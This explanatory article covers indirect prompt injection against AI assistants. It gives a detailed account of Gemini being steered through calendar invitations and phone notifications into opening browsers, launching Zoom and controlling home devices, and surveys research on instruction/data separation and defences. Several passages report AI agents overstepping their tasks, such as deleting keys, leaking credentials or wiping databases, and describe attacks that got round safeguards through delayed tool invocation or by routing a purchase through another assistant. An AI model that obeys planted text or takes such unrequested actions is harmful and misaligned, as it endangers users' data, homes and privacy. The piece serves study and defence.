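# AI assistants that take unrequested actions after reading untrusted content

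## What an unrequested action is

AI assistants are language models with access to software that does things: it sends emails, opens links, starts apps, switches on lights. To be of use they also read their users' mail, calendars, notifications and web pages, and other people wrote much of that material. Sometimes an assistant then does something its user never asked for, and often a stranger's text set it off. When the stranger intended this, security researchers call it *indirect prompt injection*: placing instructions in content that an assistant will read while it serves someone else. (Direct injection, in the usage of *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), arrives in input that goes straight to the model, such as a user's message.)

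*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes a clear case on Android. Playing a stranger, the researchers sent a user a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. Then, playing the user, they asked Gemini, Google's assistant, for the user's meetings. Gemini listed them, the user said thanks, and the phone's browser opened the stranger's website, although the user had asked only about the calendar. The visit revealed the phone's network address, and so its rough location, and started a file download.

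### The parts of an assistant

An *assistant*, or *agent*, is a language model connected to tools, which works on a user's behalf in a loop of reading, deciding and acting. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "open this address" or "send this email", and ordinary software carries it out. The model then reads the result and writes the next call. In the formal version that *AttriGuard* (2026) uses, the loop continues only while tool calls are pending. A step without a tool call ends the run with an answer or a question, and nothing more happens until the user sends another message. The "thanks" in the Gemini case mattered because it started a new run in a conversation that still contained the meeting title.

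A model's *context* is all the text and images available to it when it decides what to do next. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a test of agents on a live machine, divides the context into four parts: the developers' rules, the user's request, the agent's own history, and whatever the outside world has returned, such as emails, files and chat messages. *Untrusted content* enters through the last part. It is content that someone other than the user or the developer wrote or could have altered. The meeting title was untrusted content, unlike the user's question.

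Gemini has one more layer, an *orchestrator* model that plans the work and decides which specialised component or tool to call. One component read the calendar and a different one opened the browser. Google allowed only the orchestrator to start components and kept each component's context private. But the calendar component's output, including the event title, still went to the orchestrator.

A *screen-operating agent* uses a phone or computer by looking at the screen and tapping, clicking or typing. A *proactive agent* starts work on a schedule or in response to an event, without a new request from the user.

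### Where the line runs

An *unrequested action* is a tool call or screen action that the user did not ask for and that the user's task did not need. Without the second condition, the definition would cover nearly everything an agent does, including the calendar lookup it makes when a user asks what meetings they have.

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) give the most careful version of the test in *When Actions Go Off-Task*. They count a step as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not some other directive, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be read as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the task. People seem able to apply this test, since three annotators who labelled steps from agents' runs reached a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84. But the cases were probably clearer than those in daily use,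 because the researchers kept only successful attacks and inserted many of the other deviations themselves.

A wrong answer is not an unrequested action. In several of the scenarios that Nassi and colleagues describe, the assistant only reads out abuse or recommends an investment that the attacker chose. That can do real damage, but the user still decides whether to act on what the assistant says.

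Clumsiness alone does not make an action unrequested either. An agent that opens the wrong folder, backs out and tries another is still working on the task, and Ning and colleagues count even a failed step as aligned if it was a genuine attempt. A slip that does harm is harder to classify. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that means to save a file but clicks the delete button. They exclude this as a general mistake, since the agent understood what the user wanted and more accurate clicking would fix it. Under the definition above, the deletion is still an unrequested action because the task did not require it, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy.

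Most of the difficulty comes from actions that the user authorised in broad terms. A user who asks an assistant to "tidy up this folder" authorises some deletions without specifying which. Developers want agents to handle such requests. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from errors. OpenAI's explanation of the document adds that the model should fill in missing details on its own in agentic settings. An action is therefore requested if it falls within the scope that a sensible reader would infer from the request, even if the user never thought of it.

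Agents sometimes infer that scope badly. Jones and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to set up one restricted account and switched on password login for the whole machine. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out the agent's permissions. The rate of overstepping was 0.0% when the prompt spelled them out and 17.1% when it didn't. The second figure is more relevant because users seldom spell out permissions.

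### Three causes

The first cause is an instruction that an attacker planted, as in the calendar case. The instruction can make the assistant call a new tool, change the values in a call it was already going to make (such as the recipient of an email), or change how the model interprets an earlier result. When the instruction reaches the agent through a device's screen or apps, for example in a notification or pop-up, the attack is called *environmental injection*.

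An assistant can also mistake ordinary content for an instruction when nobody is attacking. Suppose a colleague emails her team asking everyone to cancel their Thursday room bookings. The user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox, and the assistant cancels the user's booking. The colleague was addressing people and meant no harm. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines injection by whether the source of the content had legitimate authority to direct the system. That definition would cover her email, although the paper's formal model assumes an attacker. The categories that Ning and colleagues use fit the example less well. They are obedience to malicious instructions, harm from the agent's own limitations, and harmless irrelevance. The cancellation would presumably fall into the second category, which does not reflect that a piece of text triggered it.

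The remaining cause is overreach, where the content holds no instruction and the agent does more than the task called for. Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents a casual request to clean up a folder that held two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the keys to a live service. Three of the four deleted the keys. The stated task still succeeded, so Qu and colleagues treat overreach as a failure of authorisation, not ability. In *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, four pairings of agent and model were asked to migrate a database, and all four leaked its production credentials. Overreach occurred in 19.51% of the harmless tasks in that study, but its scenarios adapt to draw out the behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often overreach happens in ordinary use.

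From the outside these causes can look identical. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents did and why, points to the weakness of a plain log: it may show that the agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Researchers who test attacks have to deal with this too. Zhao and colleagues score each run with two values, each 0 or 1. *A* is 1 if the attacker's content affected what the agent did, and *M* is 1 if the attacker's goal came about. Then

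Success = *A* × *M*,

so an agent that blunders into the harmful outcome unaided does not count as a successful attack, and nor does one that the content distracts without the goal coming about. The *attack success rate*, the usual headline number in this field, is the share of test runs in which the agent did what the planted instruction wanted. Each benchmark defines the counted runs differently, and rates from two benchmarks are rarely comparable.

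### Four conditions for an injected action

For planted text to end in an action, four things have to hold together.

1. **The assistant reads the content.** Gemini can read a phone's notifications on Android but not on iOS or the web, as the security news site The Hacker News points out. A hostile notification on an iPhone therefore has no route into Gemini's context through that feature.
2. **It treats the content as an instruction.** Developers' instructions and third-party data share a single context, and many applications have no reliable means of keeping the two apart, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).
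3. **It holds a tool that can carry the instruction out.** An attacker can make a read-only calendar assistant say false things, but cannot make it open a browser. In the Gemini demonstrations, starting other apps worked only on Android, because it relied on that system's permissions.
4. **No check stops it.** Zhao and colleagues model the check as a gate between the model's proposed call and its execution, which allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. The last of these is a *confirmation step*, a point at which the assistant must get the user's approval before it acts.

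Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes an experiment in which the fourth condition at first did not hold and then did. Researchers at the security firm Zenity got the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from buying it. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete the order. The safeguards did not block this request, and the assistant completed the order.

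An innocent email that an assistant mistakes for an order has to meet the same four conditions. Overreach has to meet only the last two, because it doesn't involve an instruction in the content. A filter that removes hostile text from emails won't help a user whose agent deletes the only copy of a password file while tidying up, but a confirmation step before deletion might.

### Two meanings of "opening windows"

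In press reports of the Gemini research, "opening windows" refers to windows in an apartment, though readers could take it to mean windows on a screen. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) lists the phrase with turning off lights and starting Zoom calls, and Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* uses the same words. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) is more exact, describing smart shutters rolling up over four windows in a Tel Aviv apartment.

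Opening the home's windows and opening a web browser were separate demonstrations. The first used the component that controls Google Home devices, and the second used one that operates the phone. Nassi and colleagues rated the risk from the windows as critical, because someone could take pictures of the user at home through them. They rated locating the user through the browser as high risk and the download as medium. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), which covers the later attack through phone notifications, also separates the two actions, listing "connected windows" under home appliances and the opening of a web address as its own item.

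### Grades of evidence

Most of the known cases are *demonstrations*, in which researchers attacked their own accounts or devices. A demonstration shows that an attack can work in the set-up the researchers chose, but people can dispute that set-up. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, told WIRED that Nassi and colleagues had changed the default setting for who may add invitations to a calendar. They replied that some of their attacks had come in through an email subject or a document title. A paper may also describe attacks that it did not demonstrate. Nassi and colleagues count fourteen scenarios, but for one of them, disinformation in the assistant's long-term memory, they cite someone else's earlier work, and they describe their self-spreading worm as something attackers could build.

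Confirmation by the vendor is stronger evidence because it makes it much less likely that the result was a quirk of one test account. SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, reported the notification attack to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that changes to its content classifier had mitigated it. Vendors' wording needs careful reading, though. In its statement on the calendar research, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but also described a high-priority effort to fix them. A missing CVE, the catalogue number that many publicly known software flaws receive, doesn't mean much here either. The Hacker News notes that SafeBreach lists none for the notification flaw, even though Google had patched it.

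Neither grade shows that anyone was harmed, and there is no sign that the Gemini attacks were used against real victims. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the notification technique in the wild. Wen said that, as of August 2025, malicious hackers had not exploited the calendar flaws, and called real prompt-injection attacks "exceedingly rare". Google has an interest in saying so, and some abuse could pass unnoticed because a plain log shows little about why an agent acted, but neither point is evidence that abuse occurred. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the calendar research as *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), and the AI Incident Database holds WIRED's report of it. These entries don't show harm to real victims either, since the only homes and phones involved belonged to the researchers.

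Overreach, which has no attacker, has caused some users to lose data outside of tests. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the coding company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and one running in the code editor Cursor that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup stored beside it.

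## Why an assistant can mistake text it reads for an instruction

Planted text leads to an action only if the assistant treats it as an instruction. An assistant can make that mistake because of how a language model receives its input.

### One sequence of tokens

A model's input is a single sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the software around the model joins all four parts of the context end to end, from the developers' rules (the *system prompt*) to the results of tool calls. Zhao and colleagues write this as a function that maps the whole context to one token sequence, from which the model chooses its next action. The user's words and a stranger's therefore reach the model through the same input.

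The software separates the text a model reads with *role tags*, which label each stretch as system, user, assistant or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes where the tags came from. Early models only continued a text, so a model given one sum might reply with another. Users got round this by laying out their prompts like a script with named speakers. Developers later replaced the speakers' names with special tags that only their own software inserts, and added more roles as needed. The tags now also serve a security function. System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it.

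Nothing enforces that ranking. A tag is one more item in the sequence, and the model has learned from training examples how to respond to it. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into the fields of web forms. Programmers fixed it with *parameterised queries*, which guarantee that the database never runs a form entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C (2025) explains why this remedy doesn't work for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, and programmers can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

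An agent's software may also mislabel outside content by passing it on under a role meant for instructions, a problem Zhao and colleagues discuss for group chats. Even a model that respected every label could then follow a stranger's instructions.

### What it means for text to influence an action

The idea has a simple formal version. An agent draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution that depends on the user's request *u* and the content *x* that it has read. Planted text *m* matters to the extent that

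P(*a* | *u*, *x* with *m*) > P(*a* | *u*, *x*).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user asks an agent for a summary of today's emails, and *a* is the action of forwarding one of them to an outside address. Without planted text, the agent does this with probability 0.001. A planted sentence in one of the emails raises the probability to 0.05, an increase of 4.9 percentage points. The agent still behaves properly 95% of the time, so a user who tried it a few times would probably notice nothing. But an attacker who sends the same email to 100 users can expect about five successes. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99%.

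*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* reports a measurement of this kind, using an assistant built on GPT-5 in pairs of conditions that differed only in the text supplied by the vendor of one option. Planted directions in that text raised simulated users' approval rate for the vendor's option by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The action *a* in this experiment is the simulated user's approval, not something the agent did unasked, so the figures measure the text's influence on the agent only indirectly.

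The inequality does not distinguish bad influence from good. If a user asks the assistant to answer a colleague's email, the colleague's question might raise the probability of one particular reply from 0.01 to 0.95 (also invented numbers), which is what the user wants. *From Agent Traces to Trust* separates influence from justification, since a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Researchers can estimate influence by removing *m* and running the agent again, but to know whether *m* justified the action, they also have to know what the user meant to delegate.

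### Why a rule against obeying content fails

Forbidding an assistant to follow instructions it finds in content does not always work. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure in a simulated email client that ran on a Phi-3 model. The system prompt banned acting on requests found in emails, and the user asked only for a summary. One email was a friendly note about a team event whose sender wanted a confirmation. It was not an attack, but the model issued a call to send the confirmation. The ban was also text in the sequence, and the model did not give it enough weight.

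A model that never followed instructions in the content it reads would fail at some tasks users give it. People ask assistants to reply to a message, or to follow the set-up steps that the IT department emailed. In these cases the instructions are in the content, and the user's request gives them authority.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit rules for telling injected instructions from other text. The system finds the passages that most influenced an agent's proposed action and gives them to a *monitor*, a second language model that checks them against the rules. The ten general rules are broad enough to classify as injection any text that asks for something beyond the user's task, draws attention to particular information, or points the user to an outside source, and plenty of ordinary office email does all three.

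For agents with tools, Wang and colleagues therefore add exemptions. They treat an instruction as harmless if it leads to a tool call that the task needs, or if the agent can't complete the task without it. They also treat content from the source that the user named as harmless, so if the task is to read an email from Alice, nothing she asks for in it counts as injection. For one benchmark only, they also exempt the mere presence of someone else's bank or contact details, which suggests how closely such rules have to fit their setting.

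The exemption for named sources is broad. Someone else may be using Alice's account, and a user who asks about "my inbox" has arguably named everyone who can write to it. Read literally, the exemption would even cover the hostile meeting title in the Gemini demonstration, because the user had asked about the calendar.

The monitor also mistakes harmless text for attacks. In one test from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks, the user wanted a pencil set. Her messages included an email from Alice, who wanted a new light bulb and offered her own account and password to pay for it. The monitor classed the email as an attack. It introduced a new task, login details and a payment, all common signs of injection, but in the benchmark it was a harmless request for a favour. Wang and colleagues conclude that such requests can be intrinsically hard to tell from attacks without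 knowing how far to trust the source. On AgentDyn, their monitor let no attacks through, while the agent completed 48.3% of its ordinary tasks. They call that relatively strong, because none of the nine defences they compared it with had both as low an attack success rate and comparable usefulness.

### Measuring the separation, and training for it

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They suspected that it works because models don't separate instructions from data but, as Zverev and colleagues note, they did not quantify this.

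Zverev and colleagues built a test of whether a model separates instructions from data. Each of its 9,160 items has a task, some data to process, and a *probe*, which is a short unrelated request. The probe appears once among the model's instructions, where the model should carry it out, and once inside the data, where it should not. So that results can be scored without human judges, each item also has a *witness*, a word that will almost certainly appear in the output if the model carries out the probe and almost never otherwise. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch. The probe is a trivia question about crows, and the witness is "murder", the name for a group of crows. Two small Gemma models classified the passage and did not answer the question, while Phi-3 did both.

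The separation score counts only items in which the witness appears when the probe is among the instructions. It is the fraction of those items in which the witness is absent when the probe is in the data. In a hypothetical example, a model that answered 8,000 probes placed among its instructions and 2,000 of the same probes placed in the data would score 6,000 / 8,000 = 0.75. Excluding the other items keeps a model from earning a high score just because it can't answer trivia.

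None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested were good at separating instructions from data, even though the template they give for GPT-4 marked off the data and told the model never to follow instructions inside it. Better prompts and further training either made little difference or made the models less useful. The researchers attribute part of the problem to how developers build chat models, which have to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input. However, the test covers only single exchanges without tools, and the models are now old.

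Developers have since tried to teach models the ranking directly. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues trained models to prioritize instructions by the type of prompt they arrive in. If this works, a planted instruction in a tool result adds little to P(*a*). But later studies, reviewed by Ye and colleagues, moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. Another study found that such training can teach a model to rely on a text's position instead of its role.

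To find out why models make this mistake, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, a *role probe*, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. The probe could therefore learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. The researchers then relabelled the user's messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. The tags had some effect on how the models represented the text, but the way it was written mattered much more.

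How strongly a planted command registered as user text also affected whether agents followed it. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on an agent summarising web pages, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. The wording could also have affected success in some other way, though the relation held when the researchers compared similar wordings. They tested models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

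Ye and colleagues also offer an explanation for why some models resist known attacks but fall for new ones. A model can ignore a planted command either because it recognizes the surrounding text as tool output, which would protect it against any wording, or because the command resembles attacks seen in training. They believe that current models mostly do the latter, and that training on more attacks then creates a new problem, because a model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will also refuse when its user makes one.

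It is less clear whether role probes could serve as an alarm. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, published in October 2026, describes an exploratory test with two other models that measured how far untrusted text registered as system text. This signal had AUROC values between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is useful but far too weak to rely on alone.

### Can the weakness be removed?

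On 8 December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He compared the model to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considered language models "inherently confusable". He advised developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

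OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) makes a similar forecast for different reasons. The company compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" because attackers will keep adapting. In its example, an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI plans to find such attacks before criminals do and retrain the agent against them, so that each new attack is harder to carry out.

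OpenAI sells the browser, so its admission that the problem will last is more credible than its optimism about managing it. Outside researchers doubted its plan to hunt for attacks. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido said in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that this catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". He wanted clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

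Neither statement proves that the problem can't be fixed. David C describes current models, and their lack of a barrier doesn't mean that nobody can build one. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes separating instructions from data in the model's architecture, and its evaluation uses the 9,160 items from Zverev and colleagues. Ye and colleagues treat a clean internal separation of roles as an open research problem. But even a model that never confused instructions with data would still have to decide what to do when its user says "do what this email asks".

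Those who expect system design to solve the problem accept that an attacker may fool the model, and use ordinary software to limit what can happen next. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a planning model that does not see the outside content works out from the user's request which steps and flows of data the task needs, and code enforces security policies on the result. Even if a planted sentence raises P(*a*), the system will not carry out *a* if the policy forbids it. The two camps are closer than they first appear, because David C, who doubts that anyone can fix the model, also favours this approach, and its designers claim guarantees only for the system around the model.

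He also relays a simpler rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Gemini would have lost the power to open the phone's browser as soon as it read the stranger's invitation. The rule would also have limited the user, who could no longer, for example, have Gemini open the link to a real meeting in the same conversation.

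Wang and colleagues raise two objections to strict policies. A policy on who may receive an email doesn't stop an attack that keeps the right recipient and adds a phishing advertisement to the message. And a planner that never sees outside content can't handle open-ended tasks whose instructions are in that content. The guarantees are therefore strongest for narrow requests, where the user has already specified most of what should happen. OpenAI advises users to make such requests, and warns against asking an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. A request that broad gives a developer little basis for deciding in advance which actions to forbid.

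## Calendar invitations and notifications that made Gemini open browsers and apps

In two linked studies, Gemini opened browsers and started apps without its users asking it to. In the first, Nassi and colleagues attacked it mainly through calendar invitations. Google then added defences, and in the second study Yair, one of the three researchers, tried to get past them with phone notifications.

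### How a calendar entry could reach the browser

At the time of the first study, Gemini's orchestrator ran on a general-purpose model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, and each component it could call had its own tools. The calendar component could list, create, change and delete meetings. The home component controlled lights, thermostats, locks and other appliances through Google Home. A component called Utilities operated the Android phone. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Utilities extension* (2024), when Utilities launched in November 2024, users could ask it to open a website, an app or a settings page, and could request several actions in one prompt.

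A stranger can put text into someone's calendar by sending an invitation, but can't send anything directly to Utilities or Google Home. Google's rules for separating components did not cover the results that components return. The calendar component has to give its list of meetings to the orchestrator so that the user gets an answer, and the list includes titles that other people wrote. The orchestrator, which can start any component, then has a stranger's text in its context. In the browser attack, that text led it to call Utilities.

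According to SafeBreach, Google had also blocked injected text from making Gemini start an unrelated component immediately. The researchers got round this with *delayed tool invocation*, in which the action comes only after the user's next message. WIRED reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, first demonstrated the technique against Gemini in February 2024. The delay probably helped because the call then directly followed a message from the user instead of outside content.

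In terms of these components, the browser attack went as follows.

1. The attacker sent a meeting invitation to the user's Google account. This took only the user's email address, provided that the calendar's settings let the invitation in.
2. The user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings. The orchestrator started the calendar component, which returned the list, including the hostile title.
3. Gemini gave the user the list. The browser was still closed.
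4. The user said thanks. The orchestrator called Utilities with the attacker's address, and the phone opened it in the browser.

Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack. The user has to do something to trigger it, such as checking their meetings, which people do several times a day.

### What the browser gave away

The phone's IP address revealed its rough location, which in the researchers' scoring means a neighbourhood or a town. They report that the file began downloading, but not that it opened or installed anything, so the demonstration falls well short of infecting the phone.

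An attacker could learn more by having Gemini put the user's data in the web address. A browser sends the address to the site's server, where whoever runs the server can read it. In this version, the researchers sent two invitations, Gemini opened an address containing the titles of six of the user's meetings, and the site logged the request. Meeting titles can reveal, for example, a job interview or a hospital appointment.

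The researchers repeated the attack with an email instead of the invitations. The web address now contained the subject line of a message the user had received. The paper describes this as exfiltration of the user's emails and rates the risk as critical. The label on the project site by Nassi, Cohen and Yair is more exact because it refers to email subjects. Subject lines can also be sensitive, but the rating is based on a larger leak than the researchers demonstrated.

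### Zoom, the boiler, the windows and a deleted meeting

Utilities could also open other apps. In another demonstration, the user thanked Gemini for the list of meetings and the phone launched Zoom, joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user. Gemini only had to open a link, because Zoom already had the permissions it needed for a video call. An attacker who can make an assistant open apps can therefore use some of the permissions the user has given those apps. The attack also worked with the hostile text in an email's subject line. Replies other than "thanks" can trigger it too. WIRED describes a case in which Zoom opened after the user answered "no" when Gemini asked if it could do anything else.

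The home demonstrations used the same method, with Google Home in place of Utilities. After the user asked about meetings and said thanks, Gemini turned on a boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights. Nassi and colleagues rated the boiler as a minor financial risk, since someone away from home might not notice for hours or days. Open windows could let in a burglar. The researchers told WIRED they believed this was the first hack of a generative AI system to have physical consequences.

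The lights are less well documented in writing than the other two appliances. The paper's appendix repeats the invitation title for the windows where it should give the one that turned on the lights, so readers have to rely on the researchers' video and WIRED's description of the apartment.

The attack that deleted a meeting involved only Gemini's calendar component. When the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, the component deleted one of them at random. The researchers also got it to add events. Stricter separation between components would not have prevented the deletion, because the component that read the hostile title could also delete meetings. Nassi and colleagues considered the damage minor because a user can reschedule, but a user who doesn't notice the deletion will miss the meeting.

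### Fourteen scenarios and the 73% figure

The paper sorts its fourteen scenarios into five classes, according to how far the attack gets beyond the text that Gemini read.

| Threat class | What the attacker gains control of | Scenarios, with the paper's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini's answers in one conversation | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
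| Long-term memory poisoning | What Gemini remembers between conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Other tools of the component that read the text | Deleting or adding meetings (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different component | Windows (critical), boiler (high), lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Another app on the phone | File download (medium), location (high), Zoom video (critical), leaked meetings (very high), leaked emails (critical), worm (critical) |

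The researchers ran eleven of the fourteen cases as separate demonstrations, leaving out the disinformation, worm and phishing cases. They argue that the phishing case follows from the spam demonstration, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and linked to it. An attacker could link to a fake login page instead, and users might trust the link more because it came from Google's assistant. It is hard to dispute that an attacker could change the link, but the claim about trust is a guess, and the study involved no users apart from the researchers.

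To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard that carmakers use for cybersecurity. They scored each scenario for financial, operational, safety and privacy impact, and the worst of the four scores counted. They then scored likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3. Nearly all the scenarios got 3 for ordinary equipment, 3 for unlimited opportunity and 3 for short preparation. They got 2 for the skill needed (roughly that of a computer science graduate), 2 for needing the user's email address, and 2 for relying on something that users often do. The average is

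(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

which is just above the 2.4 that the scheme requires for "very likely". Phishing scored lower because the user also has to hand over personal details. A grid then combined likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

The total is close to the threshold, but a scenario with moderate impact would still count as a high risk one step down, at "likely". A critic would have to remove at least five of the fifteen points to lower that rating. A more serious weakness is that none of the six factors measures how often Gemini follows the planted instructions. The score reflects how easy an attack is to attempt, so an attack that worked once in fifty tries would get the same 2.5 as one that worked every time.

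The abstract claims that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. The paper's own list doesn't give that figure. It has four critical risks, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. The likely explanation is in the paper's summary table, where the Zoom scenario takes up two columns, one for the Gemini mobile app and one for Google Assistant. Counting it twice gives 11 of 15, or 73%. Expert Insights' *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, a report from the Black Hat security conference where the team presented the work, also counts fifteen exploits. (Leaving out the three scenarios that the team did not run gives 8 of 11, which happens to be 73% as well.)

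The table also gives the file download a moderate safety impact but rates it a medium risk. Under the paper's own rules, that impact would make the download a high risk, and the share would then be 11 of 14, or 79%. But the mistake is probably in the impact cell, not the rating, because the paper defines a moderate safety impact as significant distress or small physical effects, and a download hardly fits that. None of these corrections matters much. The percentage is a share of scenarios that the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how much danger a user is in.

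### Google's reply, and the argument over calendar settings

The team reported its findings to Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and met Google staff by video on 6 March. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. On 26 June it asked the researchers to include a statement in the paper. They presented the work at Black Hat in August.

Google's statement lists more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google (2025) described its layered defences in a blog post that June. Nassi and colleagues say these measures either did not work or were not yet in place when they ran their tests, and they estimate that a good combination of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower. The date when the fixes reached users is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam*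 notes that Google could have introduced them at any time between the February report and the June post.

The word "theoretical" in Google's statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of its reply. In the longer version, Google says that the researchers' work "helped us spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". It also says that it tested its fixes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, which would be difficult if the attacks were only theoretical. Perhaps Google meant only that nobody had used the techniques against real users, which may well be true.

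Google's objection about calendar settings is stronger. Users can let Google Calendar add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they reply to the invitation by email. The paper argues that the attack is practical because most people probably keep the default setting. This argument works only if the default adds invitations from strangers, and Wen, the Google manager, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the setting from its default. If he is right, the attack is less practical against people who keep the default.

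The researchers have two better answers to Wen's objection. An attacker may be someone the user knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whose invitations the stricter setting would let through. The team had also run some attacks without the calendar. The paper describes two, the Zoom call and the leak of an email subject, in which the hostile text arrived as the subject line of an email. Both are among its four critical risks, and his objection doesn't apply to either. The evidence for attacks through document titles, which the researchers also mentioned to WIRED, is weaker. The summary table lists Google Docs as the route of attack for the abuse and spam scenarios, but the text says those demonstrations used calendar invitations.

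Google's earlier fixes did not stop all attacks through calendar invitations. In January 2026, TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* reported an attack by another security firm, Miggo. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini created a new calendar event whose description summarized private meetings. In many companies, the attacker could have read that description. According to Miggo, Google's separate model for detecting hostile prompts missed the attack because the text looked harmless. Google has since patched this flaw too.

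### Notifications as a way in

On 17 August 2025, less than two weeks after the first press reports on the calendar research, Yair reported a second set of attacks to Google. They relied on a different Utilities feature, which reads the phone's notifications to the user. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* says Utilities is designed to work automatically with Gemini on Android, though users can disconnect it.

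Google had just widened Gemini's access to phones. Malwarebytes' *No thanks* reproduces an email telling Android users that, from 7 July 2025, Gemini would be able to help with their calls, messages, WhatsApp and phone utilities whether or not they let it keep a record of their activity. These features stayed off for users who had already turned them off.

Most message notifications contain text that the sender wrote. When a user asked Gemini to read notifications, Utilities returned that text to the orchestrator, whichever app it came from, just as the calendar component had returned meeting titles. SafeBreach lists SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger as possible routes. The attacker only had to send a message, without breaking into any of these apps or getting a malicious one onto the phone.

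Yair calls the number of ways in "effectively infinite". That is a fair description of the apps, but the attack also required an Android phone on which Gemini had permission to read notifications, and the victim had to ask Gemini to read them while the hostile one was waiting. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues had warned about more dangerous attacks on systems that process messages as soon as they arrive, and gave Apple's automatic notification summaries as an example. Yair's attack was different because nothing happened until the user spoke to Gemini.

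His attacks targeted Gemini's voice assistant in particular. People can swipe down to read notifications when they are holding their phone, so they are more likely to ask for them aloud when their hands are busy, especially while driving. A driver can't safely check the screen to see who really sent a message or what else Gemini has displayed. Gemini also turns on the microphone and waits for an answer after it asks a question, which makes it easier for the attacker to get the second or third reply that the attack requires.

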